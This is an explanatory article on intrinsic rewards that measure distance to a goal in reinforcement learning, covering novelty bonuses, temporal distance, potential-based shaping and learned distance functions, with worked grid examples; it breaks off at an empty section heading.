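# Intrinsic rewards that measure distance to a goal

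## Rewards from the environment and rewards an agent gives itself

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program or a robot, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action it receives a number, called the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In most applications the reward is extrinsic, meaning that it comes from the environment or its designer, who decides, for example, how much a point in a game or a delivered parcel is worth. An agent can also compute an intrinsic reward from its own experience. The best-known intrinsic rewards are for novelty, that is, for reaching states the agent has rarely seen or cannot yet predict. Others are for getting closer to a goal, which requires some measure of how far away the goal is.

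### The reinforcement learning loop

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses a five-cell corridor as an example. The interaction stops at either end. Entering one of the end cells, the goal, gives a reward of 1, and everything else gives 0.

The *state* is the agent's true position. The *observation* is what its sensors deliver, which may be the cell's number or a camera image. If the image looks the same in all three middle cells, the agent cannot tell which of them it is in, a problem called partial observability. The agent has two *actions*, one step towards the goal or one step away. The *transition probabilities* p(s′|s,a) give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. Every step succeeds in Murphy's corridor, but on a slippery floor a step might succeed with probability 0.8 and leave the agent in place with probability 0.2. The agent usually does not know these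 probabilities, and a *world model* is an approximation of them. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, π(a|s).

What the agent tries to maximise is the expected *discounted return*,

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes a reward count for less the later it comes. With γ = 0.9, walking straight from the middle cell to the goal takes two steps and gives a return of 0.9. Stepping the wrong way and then turning round takes four steps and gives 0.9³, or about 0.73. With γ = 1, both routes give 1, so the return no longer favours the shorter route.

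The expected return from a state is its *value*, V(s). One common method, temporal-difference learning, corrects the estimate of V after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)],

where η is a small learning rate. The first time the agent enters the goal, the bracket is positive and the value of the neighbouring cell rises. On later walks the value spreads backwards, cell by cell. Many agents also keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past transitions (s, a, r, s′), and repeat the update on old transitions, so one lucky arrival can teach them more than once.

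If all the estimates start at zero and every reward so far has been zero, the bracket in the formula is zero too. The estimates then stay at zero, however long the agent walks up and down.

### Four ways an extrinsic reward can fail to inform

An extrinsic reward is uninformative when it does not help the agent tell better actions from worse ones. Sometimes it is absent because nobody has defined a task. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) deliberately withheld the score throughout training from agents in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari video games.

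More often the reward exists but is very rare. In a nine-room maze from the same study, the agent starts in the room farthest from the goal and receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. An agent with only this reward did not find the goal in any trial, so it had nothing to learn from.

Rewards can also be noisy, even when they arrive at every step. In Murphy's general formulation, the environment draws each reward from a probability distribution, so the same action in the same state may yield a different reward each time. Suppose one action yields 1.1 on average and another 1.0, both with a standard deviation of 5. The agent would have to try each about 20,000 times before the gap of 0.1 amounted to two standard errors.

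Finally, the reward may be unrelated to what the agent observes and does. Burda and colleagues let a single agent control both paddles in Pong. Every point it won was also a point it lost, so they called the extrinsic reward meaningless and measured the length of the rallies instead.

### Adding an intrinsic reward

The usual response is to add a second term:

r = r_ext + β·r_int,

where β sets the weight of the intrinsic part. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, describe a weighted sum of this kind as the main approach, and either weight can be zero. In the nine-room maze the addition made all the difference: with an intrinsic reward for surprising outcomes, the agent typically ended up reaching the goal every time. Burda and colleagues also tried five Atari games with rare rewards, giving the extrinsic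 reward a weight of 1 and the intrinsic one 0.01 without any tuning, and scores improved in four.

Adding an intrinsic term to r_ext helps most where r_ext is zero nearly everywhere, because only the intrinsic term then distinguishes between actions. It does not reduce the noise in r_ext. If r_ext is large and random, the noise can hide a small intrinsic term along with any other useful signal, while a large intrinsic term can draw the agent away from the task.

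### Novelty bonuses

In the oldest novelty bonus, the agent counts its visits to each state, N(s), and gives itself a bonus of β/√N(s). The formula uses a square root because the uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. A bonus that shrinks faster can be too weak. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof that no bonus bounded by a multiple of 1/N can guarantee near-optimal behaviour.

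Counting works in a corridor, but an agent that sees a video game through its pixels hardly ever meets exactly the same image twice, and nearly every count is zero. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a *pseudo-count*. They trained a density model, which assigns each image a probability based on the images so far, and looked at how much that probability rises after one more sighting. If ρ is the probability before and ρ′ the probability after, the pseudo-count is

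N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

For a state seen once in 100 steps, ρ is 1/100 and ρ′ is 2/101, and the formula gives exactly 1. For a new image that resembles old ones, it gives a value above zero, which is its purpose. The bonus was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), which is 0.5 for an entirely new state, about 0.05 after one visit, 0.005 after a hundred and 0.0005 after ten thousand.

They tested the bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with 24 rooms on its first level and rewards that can be hundreds of steps apart. Most published agents scored close to zero on it. Within 50 million frames, the agent with the bonus learned to get through 15 rooms.

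Prediction error is another measure of novelty. The agent learns to predict the next observation, or a compressed description of it, from the current observation and its action, and its reward is the squared error of the prediction. Errors are large in unfamiliar places and shrink with practice. Burda and colleagues used this reward in their 54 environments. In 70 to 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the agent compressed the image, it scored higher than an agent acting at random, even though it never saw the score. They attribute this to game designers laying out their games so that progress keeps showing the player something new. If so, the result is weak evidence that the reward would work in environments that weren't designed to be interesting.

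*Random network distillation*, or RND, simplifies the prediction problem. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, start with a neural network that has random weights and never changes. This target network f turns an observation x into a list of numbers with no particular meaning. A second network, the predictor f̂, trains on the agent's observations to produce the same numbers, and the bonus is the remaining error,

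r_int = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

The predictor's error is small when it has trained on many similar observations. In a test on images of handwritten digits, the error on new images of a digit was lower when the training set contained more examples of that digit. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the RND agent averaged 8,152 points. The same learning algorithm without a bonus averaged 2,497, and the average human score is 4,753.

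### Fading and noise

A novelty bonus disappears as the agent learns. The numbers above show this for a count-based bonus. The RND bonus also vanishes once the predictor has adapted well enough, which *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists as one of the method's two serious drawbacks. The policy therefore has to learn lasting behaviour from the temporary rewards before they disappear. Burda and colleagues found that it rarely did so on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*. The level has six doors but only four keys, and the agent must open two doors at the end to finish, so it has to walk past earlier doors that would give an immediate reward. The novelty gained by saving keys was too small and too distant, and the RND agent found the strategy only occasionally.

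Noise, by contrast, keeps the bonus from ever fading. Consider an agent whose reward is the surprisal of each outcome, −log p, where p is the probability its model gave to that outcome. Once it has learned a predictable transition, p is 1 and the reward is 0. For a fair coin, the best possible model gives each side a probability of ½, so every flip gives a reward of log 2, or about 0.69. This is called the *noisy-TV problem*, and the standard example is a television showing static. The same persistent error can occur without true randomness if the model is too simple or the observation leaves something out.

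Burda and colleagues tested the thought experiment by putting a TV in the nine-room maze, with an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after a long enough run. The same problem arose without a TV in the RND experiments on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random. A comparison agent, rewarded for its errors in predicting the next observation, ended up stepping back and forth across the boundary between two rooms, where it could never predict which room would come next. It averaged 400 points, far below the agent with no bonus.

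RND removes this particular trap, because the target network always gives the same output for the same observation. But the observation can be new each time, since even a screen of only 100 black-or-white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible pictures. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports that when RND receives the TV's pixels as input, it fails in the same way as plain prediction error. *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization* (2025) points out that random extrinsic rewards can have a similar effect on an agent that seeks out errors in its own value estimates. Some novelty methods are built to withstand noise, mostly by rewarding improvement in the model instead of its error, but *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still describes robust exploration around noisy TVs as an open problem.

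### Rewarding the agent for reaching a goal

We can also reward the agent for reaching a given goal g, or for being close to it, instead of for unfamiliarity. The policy then takes the goal as a second input, π(a|s,g), and is called a *goal-conditioned policy*. The simplest reward is 1 if s = g and 0 otherwise. In the corridor, the agent could have the middle cell as its goal in one episode and the far end in the next, and use the same policy for both.

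This reward stays the same however many times the agent reaches the goal. The agent gets no reward for watching static on a TV unless the picture on the screen is part of the goal. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) gives some support for this. In a grid with a noisy-TV room, an RND agent spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in that room as an agent pursuing a single goal. The two agents differed less in their results, with the noise cutting the success rate by about 11% for the RND agent and 8% for the single-goal agent.

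A reward that measures distance to a goal can be intrinsic or extrinsic, depending on who supplies it. Aubret and colleagues call the reward extrinsic when an expert writes the distance function for a particular task. It is intrinsic if the agent picks the goal or learns the distance from its own experience.

The idea goes back at least to *Learning to Achieve Goals* (1993), by the computer scientist Leslie Pack Kaelbling. The paper deals with goals that change while the agent is at work, as a delivery robot's would. Kaelbling's algorithm learned the expected number of steps to the goal, now known as temporal distance, for every combination of situation, action and goal. One step of experience could update the estimates for all goals at once, because the result of an action does not depend on the agent's goal. Her companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, reports that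 this took an order of magnitude less data than ordinary Q-learning, a standard method that learns values for actions.

Kaelbling's tables needed an entry for every goal. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, replaced the table with a neural network V(s,g) that takes a state and a goal as input and can estimate values for goals it has never trained on. In one test, they trained the network on the correct values for goals in three rooms of a four-room maze, and an agent could then use its estimates to reach goals in the fourth. They set aside what they called "the thorny issue of where goals come from".

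Murphy divides intrinsic motivation into two types. Knowledge-based methods, which include novelty bonuses, reward an agent for learning about its environment. Competence-based methods, which include rewards based on goal distance, reward it for achieving goals or mastering skills. The two types can overlap. Go-Explore, which Murphy lists as competence-based, uses novelty to choose its goals, picking rarely visited states, and then uses a goal-conditioned policy to reach them.

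In the nine-room maze, the 0/1 reward is the same as the extrinsic reward that the agent never found, and it is no easier to find when the agent gives it to itself. The agent needs some signal along the way. Murphy mentions rewarding similarity between the current state and the goal, for instance between an image and a written description. But two rooms at opposite ends of a maze can look alike, so a useful measure of closeness has to reflect how many steps the agent still has to take to reach the goal.

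## Distance to a goal and the rewards made from it

A 5×5 grid has columns numbered from the left and rows from the top. A wall separates columns 3 and 4 in rows 1 to 4, so the only way through is in row 5. The agent stands in column 3, row 1, and the goal is just across the wall, in column 4, row 1. To reach it, the agent has to walk down four cells, step right through the gap and walk up four cells, which takes nine steps.

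### Straight lines, image features and steps

The *grid distance* between two cells is the number of columns plus the number of rows between them, whether or not there is a wall in the way. Along the nine-step route, the distances to the goal are:

| Steps taken | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | 1 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
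| Grid distance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Steps left | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The correct first step increases the grid distance to the goal from 1 to 2 but reduces the number of steps left from 9 to 8. An agent that relied on straight-line or grid distance would have to take four steps in a row that increase that distance before taking one that reduces it.

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) divides the distances in common use into spatial ones, which compare two states directly, and temporal ones. Spatial distances are easy to calculate and need no map, but walls and other features of an environment can make them misleading. *Adversarial Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning* (Durugkar, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) mentions a grid in which an agent that walks off one edge reappears at the opposite edge,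 and a windy grid in which moving in one direction is easier than moving in the other.

An agent that sees only camera images has no coordinates to compare. Instead, a neural network often condenses each image into a list of numbers, its features, and the agent measures the distance between two lists. The network often learns as part of a world model that predicts features instead of states. Sommer and Schilling (2026) prove in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* that good predictions don't guarantee sensible distances. Suppose goal A's list differs from the agent's current list by 1 in the first number only, and goal B's differs by 1 in the second only. We can multiply the first number in every list by 10, and have the model divide it by 10 before each prediction and multiply it by 10 afterwards. The predictions are exactly as good as before, but A is now ten times as far away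 as B. Multiplying the second number by 10 instead makes B the farther goal.

Sommer and Schilling also compared the two kinds of distance in TwoRoom, a task in which an agent must go through a doorway to reach the other room. A standard planner tried out 9,000 action sequences in a world model before each decision and favoured those that ended closest to the goal. With the distance between image features, it reached 84% of goals 25 steps away and 13% of goals 100 steps away. With a learned estimate of the remaining steps, it reached 100% and 73%. But with a second world model, the learned estimate made no real difference at 100 steps (49% against 52%), and on a robot arm with no walls around it, the feature distance did better, with 99% against 88%. So a spatial distance can be the better choice where nothing blocks the direct way, especially if the temporal distance is only an estimate.

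### Temporal distance

Durugkar and colleagues write temporal distance, the expected number of steps d(s,g) from state s until the agent first arrives at g, as a recursion:

d(g,g) = 0,

d(s,g) = 1 + E[d(s′,g)] for s ≠ g.

The distance is one step plus the distance from wherever the agent lands. The expectation E averages over the actions the agent's policy might choose and their possible outcomes. To get the shortest possible distance, we replace the average over actions with the best action. In the walled grid, the cell below the goal has distance 1 + 0 = 1, the cell below that has distance 2, and so on around the wall, up to 9.

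The recursion also covers chance. On the slippery floor from the previous section, where a step fails with probability 0.2, a cell's distance d depends on the next cell's distance d_next:

d = 1 + 0.8·d_next + 0.2·d, so d = d_next + 1.25.

Each cell now costs 1.25 steps on average, and the whole route costs 11.25.

Temporal distance is a *quasimetric*. As *NFTR* (2026) defines the term, a quasimetric is zero from a state to itself, positive between different states, and obeys the triangle inequality

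d(s,g) ≤ d(s,w) + d(w,g)

for every intermediate state w. The inequality holds for shortest distances because going to w and then on to g is one way of getting to g, and the best way can't be longer. In the grid, the route through column 3, row 5 costs 4 + 5 = 9 steps, exactly the shortest distance, while a detour through the top left corner costs 2 + 11 = 13.

Unlike an ordinary metric, a quasimetric can give different distances from s to g and from g to s. Sommer and Schilling use the extreme case where one action leads from s to g but no sequence of actions leads back, so d(s,g) is 1 and d(g,s) is infinite. Straight-line distance and distance between image features are the same in both directions, so neither can match the temporal distance here, however well the network is trained.

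*Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (2025) points out that the triangle inequality holds for average travel times under a given policy as well as for shortest distances. This is true as long as the policy is the same on all three legs. A half-trained goal-conditioned policy may violate the inequality, because the agent may go directly from s to w and from w to g but wander when it starts at s with goal g.

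### Distance and discounted value

Discounting also favours early arrival, as in the corridor example. Durugkar and colleagues discount an arrival after T steps by γ^T, so with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the value of a state is V = E[γ^T]. (The corridor example used γ^(T−1), which changes every value by the same factor.) They show that

V(s,g) ≥ γ^d(s,g).

The inequality holds because γ^T falls steeply at first and then flattens out, so arriving some number of steps early raises it more than arriving the same number of steps late lowers it. The two sides are equal only if the arrival time is certain.

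With γ = 0.9, a route that takes exactly nine steps has a discounted value of 0.9⁹, or 0.387. A gamble that reaches the goal in either 1 step or 17, with equal chances, also has an expected length of nine steps, but its value is (0.9 + 0.9¹⁷)/2, or 0.533. The two routes are therefore equal in temporal distance, but the gamble has the higher discounted value. If the bad outcome takes 19 steps instead of 17, the gamble averages ten steps, so the fixed route is shorter by temporal distance, but the gamble still has the higher value, at 0.518.

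Temporal distance and discounted value differ most when the agent might never reach the goal. Suppose a route reaches the goal in five steps with probability 0.99 and otherwise ends in a pit with no way out. The expected number of steps is infinite, so by temporal distance this route is as bad as no route at all. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 at the goal, its discounted value is 0.585, compared with 0 for no route.

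The disagreement disappears when the outcome of every action is certain. Durugkar and colleagues prove that, in this case, the policy with the highest value also has the shortest distance. Most test mazes meet this condition. On a real robot, whose wheels slip and whose gripper drops things, the choice between highest value and shortest distance could matter.

### Four forms of reward

The 0/1 reward for reaching the goal needs a threshold δ when positions are continuous, because a robot arm will hardly ever hit a point exactly. The agent succeeds whenever it is within δ of the goal. But any fault in the distance also affects this test for success. For example, with grid distance and δ = 1, the agent in the walled grid would count as successful before its first move.

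Another option is a reward of −1 for every step until the agent reaches the goal. Without discounting, the return is exactly −d(s,g), so maximising the return minimises the distance. With discounting, the return is −(1 − E[γ^T])/(1 − γ), which ranks routes in the same order as V and so again ranks the gamble higher. Although the agent receives this reward at every step, it gives little guidance at first. An agent that has 50 steps and never reaches the goal gets a total of −50 whatever it did.

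A reward of −d(s′,g), the negative distance after each step, distinguishes between failures, but its effect depends heavily on which distance it uses. With grid distance and γ = 0.9, walking round the wall brings rewards of −2, −3, −4, −5, −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0, for a discounted total of about −17.5. Pushing against the wall forever brings −1 at every step, for a total of −10, so the best policy is never to leave the wall. With temporal distance, the total is −90 for pushing against the wall and about −28.7 for walking round it, so the agent should walk.

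Finally, a *progress reward* pays for the reduction in distance, d(s,g) − d(s′,g). In the walled grid with temporal distance, each step of the correct route earns +1. Over several steps, the sum is

[d(s₀,g) − d(s₁,g)] + [d(s₁,g) − d(s₂,g)] + … + [d(s_{T−1},g) − d(s_T,g)] = d(s₀,g) − d(s_T,g).

In the sum of rewards along a path, each intermediate distance appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Because of this *telescoping*, the total depends only on the distances at the start and end. A loop therefore earns zero total reward, since the agent loses as much moving away from the goal as it gains moving toward it.

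Because of the same cancellation, the undiscounted reward doesn't favour shorter routes. The agent earns 9 for reaching the goal from its starting cell whether it takes nine steps or 900. Discounting makes faster routes earn more, but steps forward and back then no longer cancel exactly. With a discount factor of 0.9, one step forward and one step back earn 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

### Potential-based shaping

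These loops have occurred in practice. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), illustrate the problem with a short row of states. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for moving in the right direction raises the reward for a forward move to +2, while a move back still gives −1. Moving forward and back therefore gives a net reward of 1, and without discounting, an agent that keeps doing this will eventually collect more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

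The slides explain the solution that Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proposed. We choose a function of the state, the potential Φ(s), and add to the ordinary reward

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

With Φ(s) = −d(s,g), this is d(s,g) − γ·d(s′,g), which is the progress reward with a discount factor in the right place. Over an episode, the discounted sum telescopes:

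[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the potential is zero where the episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) is left. This term depends on where the agent starts, not on what it does, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't affect which policy is best.

In the walled grid with γ = 0.9, a step down from the start earns a shaping reward of 9 − 0.9·8 = 1.8, and standing still earns 9 − 0.9·9 = 0.9. An agent that stands still forever collects a discounted total of 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9. An agent that walks straight to the goal also collects 9 in shaping rewards, plus the reward for the goal itself. Going down and back up earns 1.71, but it delays all later rewards by two steps, which shrinks the remaining 9 in shaping rewards to 7.29. The total is again 1.71 + 7.29 = 9.

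The original proof works with single actions. Let Q(s,a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting in the best possible way afterwards. It satisfies

Q(s,a) = E[r + γ·max Q(s′,a′)],

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

Q(s,a) − Φ(s) = E[r + F(s,s′) + γ·max(Q(s′,a′) − Φ(s′))].

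This is the same equation with r + F as the reward and Q − Φ as the action value. Shaping therefore subtracts the same number, Φ(s), from the value of every action in a state, which does not change their order. The paper also proves the converse, that any other added reward may lead to a worse policy in some environment unless we know more about the environment.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that in finite episodes the guarantee requires every terminal state to have a potential of zero. It also cites a proof that the guarantee still holds if the potential changes during training, which matters for an agent that is still learning its distance. The rewards still telescope if the agent subtracts the same value on leaving a state that it added on arriving there. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*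 (Bahrpeyma, 2026) adds that modern training systems bring further conditions, for example when they use replay buffers or rescale rewards.

### Shaping and the speed of learning

Since shaping doesn't change which policy is best, it can only help the agent find that policy sooner. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with shaping makes the same updates as an agent without it whose initial action values equal the potential. In the previous section, an agent whose estimates all started at zero learned nothing until it happened to reach the goal. A potential replaces those zeros with guesses. The ideal guess is the true value of each state, since the agent then has no values left to learn. For a test grid without walls, where moves succeeded with probability 0.8, Ng and colleagues set the potential to minus the grid distance divided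 by 0.8. Dividing by 0.8 gives the 1.25 steps per cell that we calculated for the slippery floor.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested how much the quality of the guess matters. In one task, LavaCrossing, a line of lava with a single opening cuts across a small grid, and stepping into the lava ends the episode. The agent sees only the cells near it, but the researchers computed the potentials from the full map and used them only during training. With a 7×7 view, the success rate, averaged over training and ten runs, was 84% with the shortest-path potential, 45% with the straight-line potential and 56% without shaping. The advantage of the shortest path over no shaping was barely significant with this view (p = 0.0499) but clearer with a 5×5 view (p = 0.007).

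The straight-line potential did not help because the hard part was finding the opening. Agents with this potential ran out of time on the near side of the lava in 23% of the final test episodes, compared with 6% for agents with the shortest-path potential. In a similar task with an ordinary wall instead of lava, the unshaped agent already scored 89% with the larger view, and neither potential improved on that.

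They also tried a bonus that rewarded progress without penalizing retreat, max(0, Φ(s′) − Φ(s)), which repeated the mistake in the bicycle experiment. None of the 20 runs learned the task, and the agents moved in loops in almost every test episode. Stepping back and forth between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, including the turns, and yields a bonus of up to 0.118. With γ = 0.99, repeating this forever gives a discounted return of about 2, which is comparable to the return from reaching the goal.

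Correct potential-based shaping also had side effects. Because the potential in the lava is zero, stepping into it from halfway along the route earns +0.5 with the straight-line potential, while the best step towards the goal earns about +0.12. Stepping into the lava gains the agent nothing over the whole episode, because it misses the later shaping rewards and the reward for the goal. But an agent that has only just begun to learn reacts to the immediate reward. In the first 500,000 steps with the 7×7 view, 53% of episodes with the straight-line potential ended in the lava, compared with 29% with the shortest-path potential and 23% without shaping.

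In the task with the ordinary wall, three of ten runs with the shortest-path potential and the smaller view never learned. Those agents moved in loops until time ran out. Without discounting, they earned more total reward when an episode ran out of time than when they reached the goal, because standing still earned a small reward. Khabibullaev and Dandekar leave the cause of the failures open. The reward for standing still looked like the cause, but two of ten runs still failed when they raised the potential by a constant so that standing still was penalized.

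### Progress minus the steps spent

A progress reward by itself doesn't penalise wasted time. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Temporal Representations for Offline Visual Control*, correct this by subtracting the number of steps. For k steps from state s_t, they define the *temporal advantage* as

A = d(s_t,g) − d(s_{t+k},g) − k.

In five steps through the walled grid, an agent that follows the correct route reduces its distance from 9 to 4. It makes 5 units of progress in 5 steps, so its advantage is 0. An agent that steps left and back, then walks down three cells, reduces its distance from 9 to 6, so its advantage is 3 − 5 = −2. An agent that stands still has an advantage of −5. When outcomes are certain and distance is measured along the shortest path, the advantage can't exceed 0 and equals minus the number of wasted steps.

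For a single step, this is the −1-per-step reward with potential-based shaping, where Φ = −d and γ = 1. The potential equals the true value, the ideal guess from above, so the best action in every state earns 0.

On the slippery floor, a successful step has probability 0.8 and reduces the distance by 1.25, for an advantage of +0.25. A slip has probability 0.2 and an advantage of −1, so the average advantage is again 0. A positive advantage can therefore mean that the agent was lucky, but it can also mean that the distance estimate was wrong.

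Yuan and colleagues use this quantity to weight training data rather than as a reward. They train a policy to imitate recorded actions, and weight each recorded sequence by exp(A/β), up to a maximum. With β = 1, the three five-step sequences above would get weights of 1, 0.14 and 0.007, so the policy would mostly copy the efficient one. The method needs recordings in which the agent often moves towards a goal. In PushT, one of their tasks, they checked 20,000 pairs of a state and a later goal, and a single step reduced the estimated distance in 81% of them.

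The resulting policies had a higher success rate than a planner that used the distance between image features, by 14.7 percentage points on TwoRoom and 30 points on a manipulation task. In PointMaze, however, they reached only 11% of goals, while unweighted imitation of the recordings reached 29%. We would expect temporal distance to help most in a maze, so this result suggests that the estimate itself can be poor.

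### Hovering next to the goal

Suppose the reward for closeness is positive, for example 1/(1 + d), and the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal. An agent that stays one step from the goal gets 0.5 per step, which adds up to a discounted total of 5 with γ = 0.9. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so the best policy is to stop just short of the goal and wait.

Durugkar and colleagues applied FAIRL, an existing imitation-learning method, to four simulated robot-arm tasks, and it failed to learn any of them. FAIRL tries to match the states an agent visits to a target distribution, and its reward is positive near the target. They hypothesize that FAIRL failed because the agent hovered. Simply rescaling the reward so that it was always negative made FAIRL do about as well as their own method, AIM, which supports the hypothesis.

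The remedy works in our example too. If we subtract 1 from the reward, the agent gets −0.5 for each step it waits next to the goal, or −5 in total, and 0 for entering it. AIM, which learns a measure of closeness from the agent's own experience, also subtracts a constant for each goal, so its reward is never above zero.

Negative rewards create the opposite problem if an episode can also end badly. With −1 per step and no discounting, an agent nine steps from the goal and one step from a pool of lava loses 9 by walking to the goal and only 1 by jumping into the lava. The designer then has to add a reward for the goal or a penalty for the lava. If the potential is zero in every terminal state, potential-based shaping can't change which policy is best, so it avoids both problems.

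### Getting stuck on the way

Even if the best policy is the right one, the agent may never find it. Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, studied a reward that depends only on where an episode ends. It is 1 within a threshold of the goal and minus the distance to the goal everywhere else. The reward is highest at the goal, but in the walled grid with grid distance, an agent that stays at the start gets −1, and one that explores as far as the gap gets −5. Each small change to the policy lowers the reward until the agent completes almost the whole route. The starting cell is a *local optimum*, and an algorithm that improves its policy in small steps tends to stay there.

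Trott and colleagues observed this in a maze in which the agent controls a moving point. With the distance reward, the agent learned to go into a corridor at the top of the maze and did not reach the goal in any of five runs. Two novelty bonuses were also tested. An agent with the RND bonus never found the goal, and one with a prediction-error bonus rarely did.

Temporal distance removes this kind of local optimum. According to the recursion, every state from which the agent can reach the goal has at least one action that reduces the shortest distance by 1 on average, so the agent never has to move away from the goal first. However, local optima can also occur without walls. In another task, the agent moved around a 13×13 grid of pixels, all off at first, and switched pixels on or off to copy a target picture. The distance was the number of wrong pixels, so the agent could always get closer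 to the goal by correcting one. But if the target has 10 pixels on, an untrained agent that switches a random pixel on is wrong in 159 of 169 cases, and the distance rises by about 0.9 on average. The agent soon learned not to switch pixels at all and never made progress.

Their remedy, *Sibling Rivalry*, runs the policy twice from the same start towards the same goal. Each run then treats the final state of the other, ḡ, as a place to avoid. Unless the run reached the goal, its reward is

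min[0, −d(s,g) + d(s,ḡ)].

The algorithm always learns from the run that ended farther from the goal. It learns from the closer run only if it reached the goal or if the two runs ended near each other.

In the walled grid, suppose one run ends at the start, right next to the wall, so that ḡ for the other run is this cell. If the other run ends in column 3, row 5, its reward is −5 + 4 = −1. If it ends one step further on, beyond the gap, its grid distance is 4 from the goal and 5 from ḡ, and the reward is 0. Every cell on the near side of the wall now gives −1 and every cell on the far side gives 0, apart from the goal, which gives 1. The reward no longer draws the agent back towards the wall, and the agent gets a higher reward by crossing to the other side.

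With Sibling Rivalry, the agent found the goal in all five runs of the point maze, and it also learned the pixel task. Trott and colleagues then had an agent build structures out of blocks in the video game Minecraft. With the plain distance reward, it stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes, but with Sibling Rivalry it learned to copy most structures accurately. Sibling Rivalry needs two complete episodes for each comparison, and the experimenter has to be able to set the start and the goal, which is easy in a simulator but harder with a physical robot.

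## How an agent learns the distance from its own experience

In the walled grid, we could count the steps to the goal because we had a map. Most agents have only recordings of their own episodes, each a list of states in the order visited. A nine-step recording from s to g shows that the agent can get there in nine steps, but not whether a shorter route exists or how often the same attempt would fail. Methods for learning a distance differ largely in how they deal with these two problems.

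### Predicting the time between two states

An agent that was in state s_i at step i and in s_j at step j of the same episode took j − i steps to get from one to the other. A single episode of 200 steps contains 20,100 such pairs. Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, trained a neural network d on them by minimising the average of

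½[d(s_i,s_j) − (j − i)]².

Fitting the distance is ordinary regression and needs no reward or goal. Once the agent has a goal g, it gives itself a reward of −d(s,g) at each step, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy. The agent then records new episodes, refits the distance and repeats the cycle.

The squared error is smallest when the network predicts the average gap, so if the agent went from s to g once in 9 steps and once in 15, the network learns a distance of 12. This is how long the agent takes on average, which can be longer than the shortest route. Data from an earlier, slower policy would keep the estimate too high, so the distance network trained only on the most recent 10,000 to 100,000 steps, depending on the task. As the policy improves, the learned distances shrink. Hartikainen and colleagues prove that if each action always has the same outcome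 from a given state and each round of training runs to completion, the policy never gets slower and keeps improving until it takes the shortest path.

Failed attempts are a harder problem because they contain no pair that ends at the goal, so they add nothing to the regression. Suppose one route reaches the goal in two steps with probability p and otherwise leads to a dead end, while another always takes three steps. The learned distance along the risky route is 2 whether p is 0.9 or 0.01, which is less than the safe route's 3. The temporal distance of the previous section, which counts failures, would be infinite for the risky route.

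An agent that always moved to the state with the smallest d would choose the risky route every time. With −d as a reward, the agent adds up the distances of all the states it passes through, so a failure reduces its total reward at every later step. This helps only if the network assigns a large distance to the dead end, even though no recording leads from there to the goal. Adding up the distances also mattered in a simulated valve-turning task where chance played no part. The agent learned with the summed reward but not when it simply minimised the distance, and the researchers write that they do not fully understand why.

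They also tried two alternatives on the valve. Learning the same distances by temporal-difference updates failed. A reward of −1 per step until the goal worked when the agent received the positions of the joints and the valve, but not when it received images. Dynamical distances worked with both kinds of input. A real robotic hand with nine joints then learned to turn a valve by 180 degrees in eight hours, using images of 32×32 pixels. Its only other guidance came from a person who chose, ten times during the first four hours, which image from the ends of its latest attempts looked closest to the desired result.

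### Regression inside a world model

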